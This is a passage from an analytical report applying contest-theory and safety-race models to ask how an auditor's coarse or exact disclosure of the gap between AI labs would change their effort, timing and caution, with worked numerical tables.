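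A close message can calm labs that exaggerate their rivals' lead only if those labs are working hard because they fear being left behind. This is true in the example of the coming breakthrough, where *C* is 0.009 and *W* is 0.207. If labs there think the race is close only 30 per cent of the time, they work at 0.147 under secrecy. The auditor cuts this to 0.072 by showing them that it is close 68 per cent of the time. Hörner's firms would react similarly.

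Some evidence suggests that people react to the fear of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate pay but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The study attributes the unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, rather than to appetite for risk alone. Because the unsafe option was both faster and more dangerous, the experiment can't show whether a frightened lab would spend more or only take less care.

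The formula also shows why an outsider who knows the true odds has more influence than one who shares the labs' beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) considers a sender who chooses what a public signal will reveal to someone with different beliefs. It gives conditions under which the sender can gain from this for almost every pair of beliefs, even where the sender would gain nothing if both sides believed the same thing. An auditor that knew what the labs wrongly believed could choose its threshold to try to calm them, and a government with the same knowledge could choose one to try to make them hurry.

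This influence should shrink as reports accumulate. The labs will eventually learn how often the race is close, *p* will move towards *q*, and the gain or loss from correcting their mistake will disappear, though the swings between close and wide messages will continue. An auditor that wants to correct an exaggerated fear might therefore do best to report once, because one that reports every quarter will eventually be back in Aoyagi's case.

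Labs can also be wrong about what a rival will do next, and telling them how close the race is does not correct that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes further than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm keeps expecting to pull ahead, so it overestimates the profit from continuing and stops only when the risk outweighs even that inflated profit.

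The opposite belief, that a rival will never stop, can be worse. Firms may suspect this of each other when they see each other's decisions only after a delay. In one version of the model, both firms would stop immediately if they could count on each other to stop, but with enough suspicion, in every equilibrium both race until disaster strikes. Learning that the rival is level would not remove this suspicion, because a rival that will never stop can be at the same point as one that is about to stop.

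## Effort before the announcement

So far this report has considered only how labs react after they hear a message. But a lab that knows an auditor will measure the gap in March can try to change it in February. The promise of a report can therefore speed up or slow down the race before the auditor publishes anything.

### When early effort stays the same

In Aoyagi's tournament, first-stage effort adds to the score that decides the prize, as it would if the employer reported nothing. It also changes the gap that the employer will report, which affects how hard both workers compete afterwards.

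In the earlier example with quadratic costs and a threshold of 1, each lab's second-stage effort costs it 0.061 of the prize after a close message and 0.010 after a wide one. The labs match each other's effort, so the message changes the cost of competing but not either lab's chance of winning. A wide message therefore saves each lab about 0.05 of the prize compared with a close one.

Working a little harder in the first stage can change the auditor's message to lab A's benefit or harm. If A would otherwise have finished the stage just under 1 unit ahead, the extra work pushes its lead past the threshold, so the auditor sends a wide message and A is 0.05 better off. If A would have finished just over 1 unit behind, the extra work pulls it back inside the threshold, so the auditor sends a close message and A is 0.05 worse off. Equal labs are equally likely to be in either position, so the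 gain and loss cancel, and first-stage effort is 0.282 with or without the auditor. Aoyagi proves that first-stage effort is also unchanged under any other rule that treats the two contestants alike, as long as they choose the same effort.

The effects no longer cancel if one lab is likely to be ahead. Suppose everyone knows that A starts 1 unit in front. Under secrecy, both labs would work at 0.220 in the first stage. With the auditor, A would work at 0.234 and B at 0.197. A tries to stretch its lead past the threshold, while B eases off because catching up would set off an intense race. Total early effort falls by about 2 per cent, but A gets further ahead.

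Effort before the announcement also depends on what the auditor measures. Aoyagi notes that information about the sum of the two contestants' scores, unlike information about the difference, pushes both in the same direction. If an auditor reported the labs' combined progress, both could have a reason to work harder beforehand, or both could have a reason to hold back.

### Announcing only that everyone did badly

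Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, find that a firm that wants the most effort should disclose results only if all its workers performed poorly. In an earlier draft, which Aoyagi summarizes, each of two workers either succeeds or fails at each stage, and the firm announces whether both failed or at least one succeeded. The announcement that both failed is the closest published equivalent to "nobody is far ahead", since it tells the workers they are level. But the firm doesn't tell workers who have both succeeded that they are level.

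A small contest of this kind shows how the rule works. At each stage, a worker who exerts effort e succeeds with probability e and bears a cost of e²/2. Whoever has more successes after two stages wins a prize of 1, and a coin flip settles ties. The workers don't see their own results. The table gives each worker's equilibrium effort, averaged over the possible results.

| What the firm announces after the first stage | First-stage effort | Second-stage effort | Total |
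|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.76 |
| Everything, including who leads | 0.387 | 0.405 | 0.79 |
| Whether the workers are level | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.80 |
| Whether both failed | 0.433 | 0.377 | 0.81 |
| Whether both succeeded | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.75 |

Workers who know they are level each put in effort of 0.5 in the second stage, which is hard on both. Under the "both failed" rule, a worker who succeeds when its rival fails prevents that announcement and has an easier second stage. If its rival has succeeded, its own success doesn't affect the announcement. So an early success can spare a worker the harder second stage but can never cause it, which makes early effort more attractive.

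If the firm announces whether the workers are level, an early success breaks a tie if the rival failed and creates one if the rival succeeded. Failures are more common in this example, so early effort still rises, by 10 per cent. If successes were more common, early effort would fall.

Goltsman and Mukherjee warn that policies that raise effort in the final stage may reduce it in the intermediate stage. In the table, naming the leader produces the most second-stage effort, because a worker who knows they are behind works harder to catch up. But that extra effort makes an early lead less valuable, so early effort is much lower than under the "both failed" rule.

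Someone who wants less effort would reverse the rule and have the firm speak only when both workers have succeeded. An early success can then cause the hard fight but can't prevent it, and total effort is about 2 per cent lower than if the firm said nothing. The auditor's message that the race is close corresponds to announcing whenever the workers are level, whether both have done well or both badly. In this contest, that rule raises total effort by about 5 per cent, and the whole increase comes before the announcement.

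### Working to look strong

To discourage its rival, a lab might also work harder before a report. In Ederer's tournament between contestants of unknown ability, feedback does not change early effort if ability adds to the score, as in Aoyagi's model. If ability multiplies effort, contestants who doubt their ability work less, so each gains if its rival loses confidence.

A contestant can try to bring this about by working harder in the first stage. The extra effort moves the reported gap in its favour, and the rival can't see how much of the gap came from effort, so it attributes some of it to ability. Ederer calls this signal-jamming. In equilibrium nobody is fooled, because each contestant expects the other to do it and allows for it. But a contestant who stopped would look weaker than it was, so both continue. If everyone already knew everyone's ability, this reason for early effort would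 disappear.

Total effort can still fall. In Ederer's numerical examples where luck follows a bell curve, exact disclosure raises total output when abilities vary a lot, because the extra early work and better allocation of later work outweigh a drop in second-stage effort. When abilities vary half as much, exact disclosure lowers both total effort and total output.

Ederer compares only exact disclosure with no disclosure. A message that names no leader should weaken signal-jamming, since a contestant who doesn't know its own score can't tell from the message whether it is stronger or weaker than its rival. But labs know their own progress. A lab that has achieved little will guess that it is behind when it hears such a message, so its rival still has some reason to impress it.

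### Stopping at the threshold

Unlike players in a tournament with luck, players in an all-pay auction can choose exactly the effort needed to produce a particular announcement, because their effort fully determines their progress. Goel and colleagues analyse a two-stage version in which the auctioneer announces after the first stage whether each player's bid has reached a cutoff. Let the prize be 1 and the cutoff 0.25.

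A bid costs the same in either stage, so the only reason to bid early is to influence the announcement. Suppose a player hears that its rival reached the cutoff and believes the rival bid 0.4. The player will then give up 40 per cent of the time. The rival could bid only the cutoff, 0.25, add nothing later, and still win 40 per cent of the time, for an average profit of 0.15. Such a profit is impossible only if players believe that anyone who reached the cutoff bid exactly 0.25. In equilibrium, early bids are therefore either zero or exactly at the cutoff, a pattern economists call bunching.

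At most one of the players bids early. If both bid 0.25, the bids would cancel out and each player would waste a quarter of the prize's value, so either would do better to bid nothing. The theory doesn't determine which player should hold back, and if they fail to coordinate, both may waste their bids.

Bunching brings spending forward but doesn't change the expected total. If one player bids 0.25 early, the discouragement effect cuts new spending after that to 0.75, so the total is still 1. Goel and colleagues prove that expected total spending equals the prize, and that neither player makes a profit on average, whether the auctioneer announces everything, nothing or only who has passed a cutoff.

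If an announcement gives the leader but not the margin, neither player bids early, because any positive bid could be slightly smaller and still earn the same announcement. A fixed margin makes it worthwhile to bid up to a particular point.

The cutoff in this model is on each player's own bid, whereas the auditor's threshold is on the gap between labs, but the same reasoning applies if one lab holds back. The other lab can then get a wide message with the least effort by leading by exactly *b*, so leads should bunch there. A leader that preferred a close message, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, would stop just short of *b*. Real leads would probably bunch less neatly, since nearly 40 per cent of early bids under the cutoff rules in the paper's laboratory experiment were neither zero nor at the cutoff.

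### More than two contestants

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that results that hold for two players can fail for three. In its model, players arrive in turn, each chooses its effort once, and the organizer can publish the total effort so far at fixed points. Each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort, as in the textbook contest.

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 whether or not the second player sees what the first has spent. A player's best reply is highest when its rival spends 25, so a small change in the first player's spending from that level hardly changes the second's.

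With three players, each spends about 22 if spending is secret, for a total of 67. If each can see what earlier players spent, they spend 36, 26 and 17, for a total of 79. Total spending is high enough that when an early player raises its spending, later players cut back, which gives early players a reason to spend more. The later players cut back by less than the early ones add, so the total rises. Every player ends up worse off, even the first, whose expected profit falls from 11.1 to 9.6. A single disclosure, after either the first or the second player, would bring the total to 75.

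The effect becomes very large as more players join. Five players who can see how much earlier players have spent will together spend more than 24 who can't. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) finds that, in large contests, secrecy also minimizes the highest effort by any one player, which matters if the fastest lab creates most of the danger.

Hinnosaar's model excludes all-pay auctions and tournaments, and labs can change their spending many times. The model also concerns the disclosure of effort itself. If its spending plans become public, a lab can build a large data centre partly to deter others. An announcement that nobody leads by three months would usually be the same with or without the data centre, so coarse disclosure removes most of this reason to build, except for a lab whose lead is already close to three months.

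### Where to put the threshold

*Performance Feedback with Career Concerns* (Hansen) studies what happens when a firm reveals some results exactly and groups the rest together. A worker tries to convince an employer that the worker's ability is above a promotion standard. The employer sees the worker's output, subtracts the effort it expects, and attributes the remainder to ability and luck. The worker therefore benefits if the employer expects little effort in the second period.

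Suppose the worker knows its exact first-period result. If that result is above the standard, a higher one makes the promotion safer, so the employer expects less effort later and credits more of the later output to talent. This gives the worker an extra reason to work early. If the result is below the standard, a better one brings the worker closer to promotion, so the employer expects more effort later and the worker has a reason to hold back early. If the firm groups results together, a slightly better result usually doesn't change what the worker is told, and neither incentive arises.

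To create the most value for itself and the worker together, the firm would reveal results in a band above the standard and group the very high results with everything below the band. Revealing very high or very low results adds little to early effort and makes later effort vary more, which reduces that value. To get the most effort, the firm would reveal every result above the standard. Hansen's logic implies that a firm that wanted less early effort would reveal bad results exactly and group the good ones. The worker has no rival in this model, so the advice does not transfer directly to a race. But an auditor who can send one of two messages also groups results, and a lab far from the threshold has little reason to change its plans.

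When one lab is known to lead, the auditor can limit the distortion in early effort by choosing the threshold carefully. In the example where A starts 1 unit in front, a threshold of 1 raises A's early effort by 7 per cent and lowers B's by 10 per cent, compared with secrecy. A threshold of 2 raises A's by only 3 per cent and lowers B's by 4 per cent. With a threshold of 3, both changes are below 1 per cent, but the auditor then sends the "close" message about 98 per cent of the time, so the labs learn very little from it. The distortion is greatest when the threshold is near the gap that everyone expects, where the labs are also most uncertain about which message they will hear.

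Bunching is easier to prevent. The auditor could choose the threshold in advance, deposit it with a third party, and reveal it only with the message. Labs could still check that the auditor had not picked the threshold to suit the gap, but they could not stop exactly at it, because they would not know it beforehand. Each increase in a lead would bring a small chance of crossing the threshold, so the incentive would be spread over many gaps but not removed. An auditor that reported every quarter would have to draw a new threshold each time, because labs would aim at the old one.

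Neither method stops unequal labs from trying to influence the report. They try because the message will change how hard the labs race afterwards, and an auditor that wants to calm the race needs the message to have that effect.

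## When a rival's progress shows that the goal can be reached

In most of the models so far, the players know that somebody can win the prize, but not who will. A lab trying to build something new may also doubt that anyone can build it. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, explains why a firm would then have mixed feelings about a rival's success. The firm is now further behind, but the project may be easier than it looked ("If you can do that, why not me?").

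Bimpikis and colleagues call the gain in confidence the "encouragement effect". Their "competition effect" is the drop in the chance of winning, which is the same as the discouragement effect in the earlier models.

An auditor who reports the gap between labs reveals only their relative progress. Labs are encouraged by absolute progress, meaning how far anyone has got. They can't tell this from the gap, because two labs can be level whether both have succeeded or both have failed.

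### Level after success and level after failure

Suppose two labs want to make the same breakthrough, and both think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is possible. If it is, a lab that works on it for a year has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. Each lab sees only its own result. At the end of the year, the auditor sends a close message if both labs have succeeded or both have failed, and a wide message if only one has succeeded. The table shows the expected results of 100 such races.

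| Result | Number of races | Races in which the breakthrough is possible | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 45 | 45 | Close |
| Only A succeeds | 15 | 15 | Wide |
| Only B succeeds | 15 | 15 | Wide |
| Both fail | 25 | 5 | Close |

We can apply Bayes' rule by counting races. Lab A fails in 40 races, and the breakthrough is possible in 20 of those, so after failing, A puts the chance that it is possible at 50 per cent. If A then hears the close message, it learns that B failed too. Both labs fail in 25 races, and the breakthrough is possible in 5 of those, so A's estimate drops to 20 per cent. The wide message would raise it to 100 per cent, because B must have succeeded.

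If A has succeeded, it already knows that the breakthrough is possible, so it learns only about B from the close message. B succeeds in 45 of the 60 races in which A does, so the message raises A's estimate of the chance that B has caught up from 75 to 100 per cent, showing A that it has no lead. If A has failed, it learns from the same message that the breakthrough may be impossible. An investor who knows neither lab's result becomes slightly less confident that the breakthrough is possible, and their estimate falls from 80 to 71 per cent.

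Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, used these odds in one version of a laboratory contest. Two players competed for $40 over two rounds, and each attempt cost $6. The following figures assume that players who succeed split the prize equally. If a player fails in the first round and learns that the rival succeeded, a second attempt is worth $15 on average, because it has a 75 per cent chance of winning half the prize. If the player learns that the rival also failed and will try again, the attempt is worth only $3.75, which is less than it costs. A player who hears nothing about the rival can expect $7.97, so a second attempt is worth making.

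The 56 participants behaved much as predicted. Players who shared the prize and didn't see each other's results tried again about 60 percentage points more often than players in a winner-takes-all contest who learned that both had failed. When players shared the prize and saw each other's results, they tried again about 59 percentage points more often after a rival's success than after a rival's failure.

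### When silence makes players give up

Bimpikis and colleagues study a longer race with two stages. The first stage may be impossible, but anyone who passes it knows that the second is possible. The race ends when somebody completes the second stage. Players choose how hard to work at every moment, and breakthroughs come at random, but more often to those who work harder. An organiser sees when a player passes the first stage and decides when to announce it.

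Suppose that each player starts out 50 per cent confident that the first stage is possible and that, if it is, a player takes a year on average to pass it. Suppose also that the second stage is too long for anyone to finish within the year. After a year of failure, a player with no information about its rival is 27 per cent confident that the first stage is possible. If the organiser announces every success immediately, a year without an announcement means that both players have failed, and confidence falls to 12 per cent.

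If both players give up when their confidence falls to 25 per cent, they work for about 13 months if progress is kept secret, but for less than 7 months if it is announced immediately. When the goal is reachable, at least one of them passes the first stage 89 per cent of the time with secrecy and 67 per cent of the time with announcements.

A player who hears nothing may also suspect that its rival has already passed the first stage, which makes passing it less valuable. Bimpikis and colleagues allow for this and still find that, for the same expected prize money, silence makes it more likely that somebody reaches the goal. But silence can also lead one player to give up, thinking the goal impossible, when its rival is already halfway there. The race then takes longer because only one player is left.

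An announcement prevents this only if the final prize is large enough to keep the follower in. Let *c* be the cost of a year's work, λ the rate at which a working player passes the first stage, and μ the rate for the second. If we ignore discounting, the leader carries on if the prize is at least *c*/μ, while the follower needs

(*c*/μ) × (1 + 2μ/λ).

If the second stage takes ten times as long as the first, the follower needs a prize only 20 per cent larger than the leader needs. If it takes half as long, the follower needs a prize five times as large. A rival's success is therefore more likely to keep a follower working when most of the race still lies ahead. Ding similarly argues that a competitor's response to a safety warning would reverse if the other lab's lead were insurmountable.

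Bimpikis and colleagues also consider the end of a race, when everyone knows that the goal is reachable and only competition matters. With a modest prize, a follower quits as soon as it learns that its rival has passed the first stage. If progress isn't disclosed, a player still in the first stage grows more pessimistic, as described earlier, and eventually cuts its effort, though not to zero. It settles at a level of effort where its suspicion that it has fallen behind stops growing, because each day that the rival fails to finish the race offsets the extra chance that the rival has passed the first stage.

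If the organiser now announces that neither player has passed, both return to full effort. In the doubtful race, the same announcement could make both give up. An auditor would have to know how confident the labs were before it could predict which would happen.

### Why a delayed announcement can keep effort high

Bimpikis and colleagues propose a silent period for races whose goal may be unreachable. The organiser says nothing about the first stage until a fixed date, then reveals any progress. Before that date, players learn nothing from the lack of news, so they lose confidence only through their own failures. On that date, a player who was about to give up may learn that its rival has completed the first stage and decide to stay. If neither has completed it, both quit.

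This policy always does better for the organiser than immediate announcements, as long as the final prize is just large enough to keep a follower in the contest. When the second stage is very long, it also does better than announcements made after a random delay, and better than complete silence if the players start out doubtful enough. A random delay works less well because the organiser could speak at any moment, so each day without an announcement makes the players slightly more doubtful that the goal can be reached.

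When everyone knows that the goal is reachable, delaying progress reports gives the follower time to pass the first stage before it learns it was behind. Regular reports also let the organiser dispel unfounded suspicion that a rival is ahead. For races with many stages, Bimpikis and colleagues conjecture that the gaps between reports should lengthen as the first doubts fade, then shorten towards the end.

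The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations by 10 per cent, had a live leaderboard. But Netflix awarded its progress prizes once a year, and most teams posted their results close to the deadline, which created a silent period that no rule required.

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) find that hiding success raises effort only if the players share the prize. Their model has any number of players and an organiser who wants just one breakthrough. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, a player's effort can win it only if all its rivals have failed. The possibility that a rival has secretly succeeded cannot encourage the player, because its work would then be wasted, so the organiser does best to announce a success at once.

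If everyone who succeeds shares the prize, a hidden success is no longer purely bad news, because it would mean that the goal is reachable and part of the prize is still available. In a broad class of contests, the organiser's best rule is then to stay silent until a certain number of players have succeeded. That number is the largest *n* for which a player who knew the goal was reachable would still work for 1/*n* of the prize. Suppose the prize is 100, a year's work costs 30, and a working player succeeds once a year on average. A third of the prize is worth the cost and a quarter is not, so the organiser makes the announcement at the third success, and everyone else stops.

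When the winner takes everything and results stay hidden, the theory predicts that a player who fails once will quit, but many of Deck and Kimbrough's participants tried again. Hiding results may therefore sustain effort in more kinds of race than the theory predicts.

Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, assume that players know the goal can be reached, and let the organiser choose how to divide the prize, how the contest ends and what feedback players get. Players will not on average spend more on effort than the prize is worth, so a contest draws the most effort possible if it always awards the prize and leaves the players no expected profit.

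One contest that achieves this runs in cycles. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, a year's work costs 75, and a working player succeeds once a year on average. Each cycle then lasts about eight months, during which the players learn nothing about each other. At the end, anyone who has succeeded shares the prize. If nobody has, the organiser announces this and starts another cycle. Without the restart, each player would think it more and more likely that its rival had already succeeded and that they would have to share the prize, so it would stop working. Ely and colleagues describe the news that nobody has succeeded as "resetting" the players' incentives.

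The quickest way to draw the same effort is to let the follower keep trying after its rival succeeds. In this example, the second player has about five months to succeed after the first does. If it succeeds in time, it gets 75 and the first player keeps 25. Otherwise, the first player keeps all 100. Together they spend 100 on average, compared with 75 in a contest that ends at the first success.

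### The same results for someone who wants less effort

All three papers advise an organiser who wants more work or a quicker discovery. Someone who wants a slower race can reverse the advice, but must first decide whether the danger lies in reaching the goal at all or in reaching it too soon. When players doubt that the goal can be reached, announcing progress immediately makes success less likely, because players who keep hearing of no progress give up early. But if one player gets through the first stage, the news keeps its rival in the race, and the goal is reached sooner. With silence, success is more likely but takes longer when it happens. If extra time lets safety research accumulate, as in Gan's model of an AI takeoff, silence could be safer even though it makes reaching the goal more likely.

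The advice is easier to reverse when nobody doubts that the goal can be reached. An organiser who wants calm would then avoid regular reports that nobody is ahead, because without them competitors increasingly suspect that a rival is ahead and reduce their effort. Under Ely and colleagues' assumptions, the organiser would also end the contest at the first success.

An AI auditor could follow only part of this advice, because it would control the feedback but not the prize or how the race ends. Halac and colleagues' work suggests the right feedback depends on both. If one lab would capture the whole market, keeping a breakthrough secret wastes some of its rivals' work but also makes them more cautious about starting it. If several labs could share the market, the possibility of a secret breakthrough may encourage labs that doubt the goal can be reached to keep trying.

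The auditor could also announce absolute progress, for example by reporting that no lab has yet made a particular breakthrough. That would more reliably discourage a lab unsure whether the goal can be reached than a statement that the gap is small, which could also mean that every lab had succeeded. But if labs knew that the auditor reported only failures, they would infer from its silence that a lab had succeeded.

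### How much doubt is left

Frontier labs express little public doubt that they can reach their main goal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the leaders of the most influential AI companies say they expect artificial general intelligence, or something similarly powerful, soon. When the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, they were proposing to slow progress that they expected to continue.

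Labs may express more confidence in public than they have in private, since confidence helps to attract investors. But we can see what growing confidence does by changing one number in Deck and Kimbrough's contest with a shared prize. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a player who has failed once, if the rival will also try again unless it has already succeeded.

| Initial confidence that the goal is reachable | Confidence after learning that both have failed | Value of another attempt if both have failed | Value of another attempt if the rival has succeeded |
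|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $3.75 | $15 |
| 95% | 54% | $10.18 | $15 |
| 99% | 86% | $16.14 | $15 |
| 100% | 100% | $18.75 | $15 |

If the player is 80 per cent sure that the goal can be reached, a rival's success keeps the player going. At 100 per cent, a rival's success can only reduce the player's share, so news that the rival is level is worth more. The switch comes at about 98 per cent. That is so high because a single attempt is very likely to work if the goal can be reached, so two failures are strong evidence that it can't. If an attempt succeeded only a quarter of the time, the switch would come at about 70 per cent.

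In the overall race to more capable AI, the labs are probably past the point where a rival's progress mainly shows that the goal can be reached. If so, telling them that nobody is far ahead would have almost no effect on their belief that the goal is reachable. It would affect them through competition, as in the models where the labs have no doubt that the goal can be reached.

There is much more doubt about particular breakthroughs, and the encouragement effect is easy to see there. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the rest. A week later, OpenAI announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which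 concerns the equations of fluid flow. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted by Willison (2026), warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

It is harder to show that the news alone made the difference. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method to one by two outside mathematicians, although OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it. Access to a rival's methods can speed progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared periods of innovation competitions when contestants could see the best solutions with periods when they could not, and found about 2.3 times as many new records in the open periods. An auditor's message about the gap would reveal no methods, so its effect should be smaller.

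Of the two messages, the wide one is more likely to encourage a lab. A lab that knows it has made no unusual progress would learn that a rival is well ahead, and might conclude that the rival has found a method worth looking for. If the lab thought it could still catch up, it might search harder, much as OpenAI did after the rumour.

Doubt about whether the goal can be reached can also make restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing to build superintelligence. It finds that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure that racing could succeed. A message that the gap is wide would remove some of that doubt if it convinced the follower that the leader had made a breakthrough. A message that the gap is small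 would leave the doubt in place, or deepen it if both countries had made little progress.

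## Caution when rivals learn that they are close

Telling labs about the gap between them may also change how cautious they choose to be. The standard model of this choice comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and Emery-Xu and colleagues built on it to create the race described in the opening section. Each lab's capability *x* is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *R* (written μ in the papers), with every value equally likely. As before, a lab with safety level *s* has a performance of *x* − *s*. In the 2013 model the lab with the higher performance always wins, which amounts to unlimited decisiveness.

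Giving up all caution raises a lab's performance by one unit, so *R* measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. In the examples below, *R* is 3 and enmity η is 0.9 unless stated otherwise. At that level of enmity, a lab values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.1 and a disaster at 0.

### Caution under secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues find that a lab racing in secrecy chooses a caution level of *s* = *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where *x* is the lab's capability. If η is 0.9, a lab with a capability of 1 chooses about half the maximum caution, and a lab with a capability of 1.9 or above chooses the maximum.

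We can check this by supposing that the lab cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. If the lab would have won without the cut, which has probability *x*/*R*, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The expected loss from the cut is therefore ε*x*/*R*.

In return, the lab overtakes some rivals that would narrowly have beaten it. Such a rival has about the same safety level, so beating it gives the lab *s* instead of (1 − η)*s*, a gain of η*s*. Stronger labs are more careful, so performances are closer together than capabilities. Under the rule above, a lab's performance is η*x*/(1 + η), so a cut of ε overtakes rivals across a capability range of ε(1 + η)/η. Multiplying that range by η*s* and dividing by *R* gives a gain of ε(1 + η)*s*/*R*, which equals the cost when *s* = *x*/(1 + η).

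Under this rule, the more capable lab wins and a lab cuts corners only if it is weak, so a careless winner is rare because both labs must be weak. The overall risk of disaster is (1 + η)²/(3*R*²), or 13.4 per cent in the example.

### Caution when both can see the gap

If each lab can see the other's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must be less safe by slightly more than Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/η, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower an incentive to overtake.

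The leader can be fully careful if its lead is 0.9 or more. With a lead of 0.3 it is a third as careful as it could be, and with no lead it takes no care, however capable it is. The overall risk is η/*R* − η²/(3*R*²), which is 27 per cent in the example, twice the risk under secrecy.

When capability matters more, the risk falls faster under secrecy than under exact disclosure. Doubling *R* to 6 cuts the risk under secrecy to 3.3 per cent, because the chance that both labs are weak falls with the square of *R*. It only roughly halves the risk under exact disclosure, to 14.3 per cent, because the chance that the two labs are close falls in proportion to *R*.

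Exact disclosure can also be the safer policy. If *R* is 1 and η is 0.5, even the strongest lab cuts corners under secrecy, and the risk is 56 per cent. Under exact disclosure it is 42 per cent, because labs that can see a clear gap stop competing. For *R* of at least 1 + η, the two formulas make exact disclosure riskier when

*R* > ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η).

Emery-Xu and colleagues give this condition with (1 + η)³ instead of (1 + η)² in both the draft and the journal version, which looks like a misprint. With η at 0.9, the cube would make secrecy riskier than exact disclosure for any *R* below 2.8, but at *R* = 2 the formulas give a risk of 30 per cent under secrecy and 38 per cent under exact disclosure.

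Armstrong and colleagues also consider labs that do not know even their own capability. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Such a lab has an even chance of winning, and a cut in safety raises that chance by only ε/*R*. The lab therefore chooses *s* = *R*/(2η), again up to 1, so in the example everyone is fully careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this kind of ignorance is never riskier than secrecy. But an auditor cannot make a lab forget its own results, so the useful comparison is with secrecy.

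Adding labs usually raises the risk. With five labs instead of two, the risk in the example rises from 13.4 to 46 per cent under secrecy and from 27 to 51 per cent under exact disclosure. Under secrecy, however, more labs can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal. At *R* = 8, it is 1.9 per cent with two labs and 1.0 per cent with five, because all five would have to be weak for a careless lab to win.

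### Telling labs only that they are close

Neither paper considers a coarse message, so the following calculation is original to this report. It sets the auditor's threshold *b* at 1 unit of capability and still assumes that luck has no effect.

When a lab with a capability of 2 is told that its rival is close, it knows that the rival's capability is between 1 and 3. Its expected chance of beating the rival falls from two in three under secrecy to one in two. Caution benefits the lab only if it wins, so the lab now has less reason to be cautious and gives up some caution for speed.

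The earlier balancing argument shows how much. The cost of a cut is proportional to the range of weaker rivals that the lab would have beaten anyway. Under secrecy that range is *x*, but after a close message it cannot exceed *b*. A cut of ε overtakes rivals across a range of ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Cost and gain balance when *b* = η*s*/(1 − *s*′), or

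*s*′ = 1 − η*s*/*b*.

This applies to labs with capabilities above *b*. A lab below *b* already knew that any weaker rival was within *b* of it, so the message rules out none of the rivals it expected to beat, and its safety level stays at *x*/(1 + η). When *b* is 1, a lab above that point chooses a safety level of 1.11 − 0.585*e*^(−0.9(*x* − 1)) and reaches full caution at a capability of 2.85 instead of 1.9.

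After a message that the gap is wide, every lab is fully careful. The follower is at least 1 unit behind, and dropping all its caution would gain it only 1 unit, so it can't win. The leader can't lose, even with full caution. A lab in the middle of the range may not know whether it is far ahead or far behind, but full caution is best for it either way.

A few pairs of labs show who reacts to the close message. The table gives the risk of disaster for each pair.

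| Capabilities | Secrecy | Close message | Exact disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 68% | 68% | 89% |
| 1.9 and 2.0 | 0% | 13% | 89% |
| 2.5 and 2.6 | 0% | 3% | 89% |

Moderately strong labs become less cautious when they learn that their rivals are close, because they had been careful in the belief that they were probably ahead. Weak labs were already cutting corners, so they don't change. Lab A in the opening example would also become less cautious if it had thought it was well ahead. Telling labs only that they are close still does far less harm than telling them the exact gap. A lab that knows only that its rival is within 1 unit keeps some caution because it may be ahead by a good part of that unit, while a lab that knows its lead is 0.1 keeps almost none.

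The next table averages over all possible pairs.

| Pairs of labs | Share of all pairs | Secrecy | Coarse disclosure | Exact disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 apart | 56% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 48.6% |
| 1 or more apart | 44% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 13.4% | 14.4% | 27.0% |

Close pairs are more dangerous than distant ones even under secrecy, because two weak labs are always close to each other. When the auditor tells a pair that they are close, their risk rises by 4.3 percentage points, or a fifth. Close pairs make up just over half of all pairs, so this adds 2.4 points to the average risk. Telling distant pairs that the gap is wide removes their remaining risk, which lowers the average by 1.4 points. Overall, the auditor's messages raise the average risk by about 1 point.

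Changing the threshold changes this balance.

| Threshold *b* | Chance of a close message | Risk after a close message | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51% | 30.2% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 56% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| 1.25 | 66% | 20.4% | 13.5% |
| 1.9 or more | 87% or more | 15.4% or less | 13.4% |

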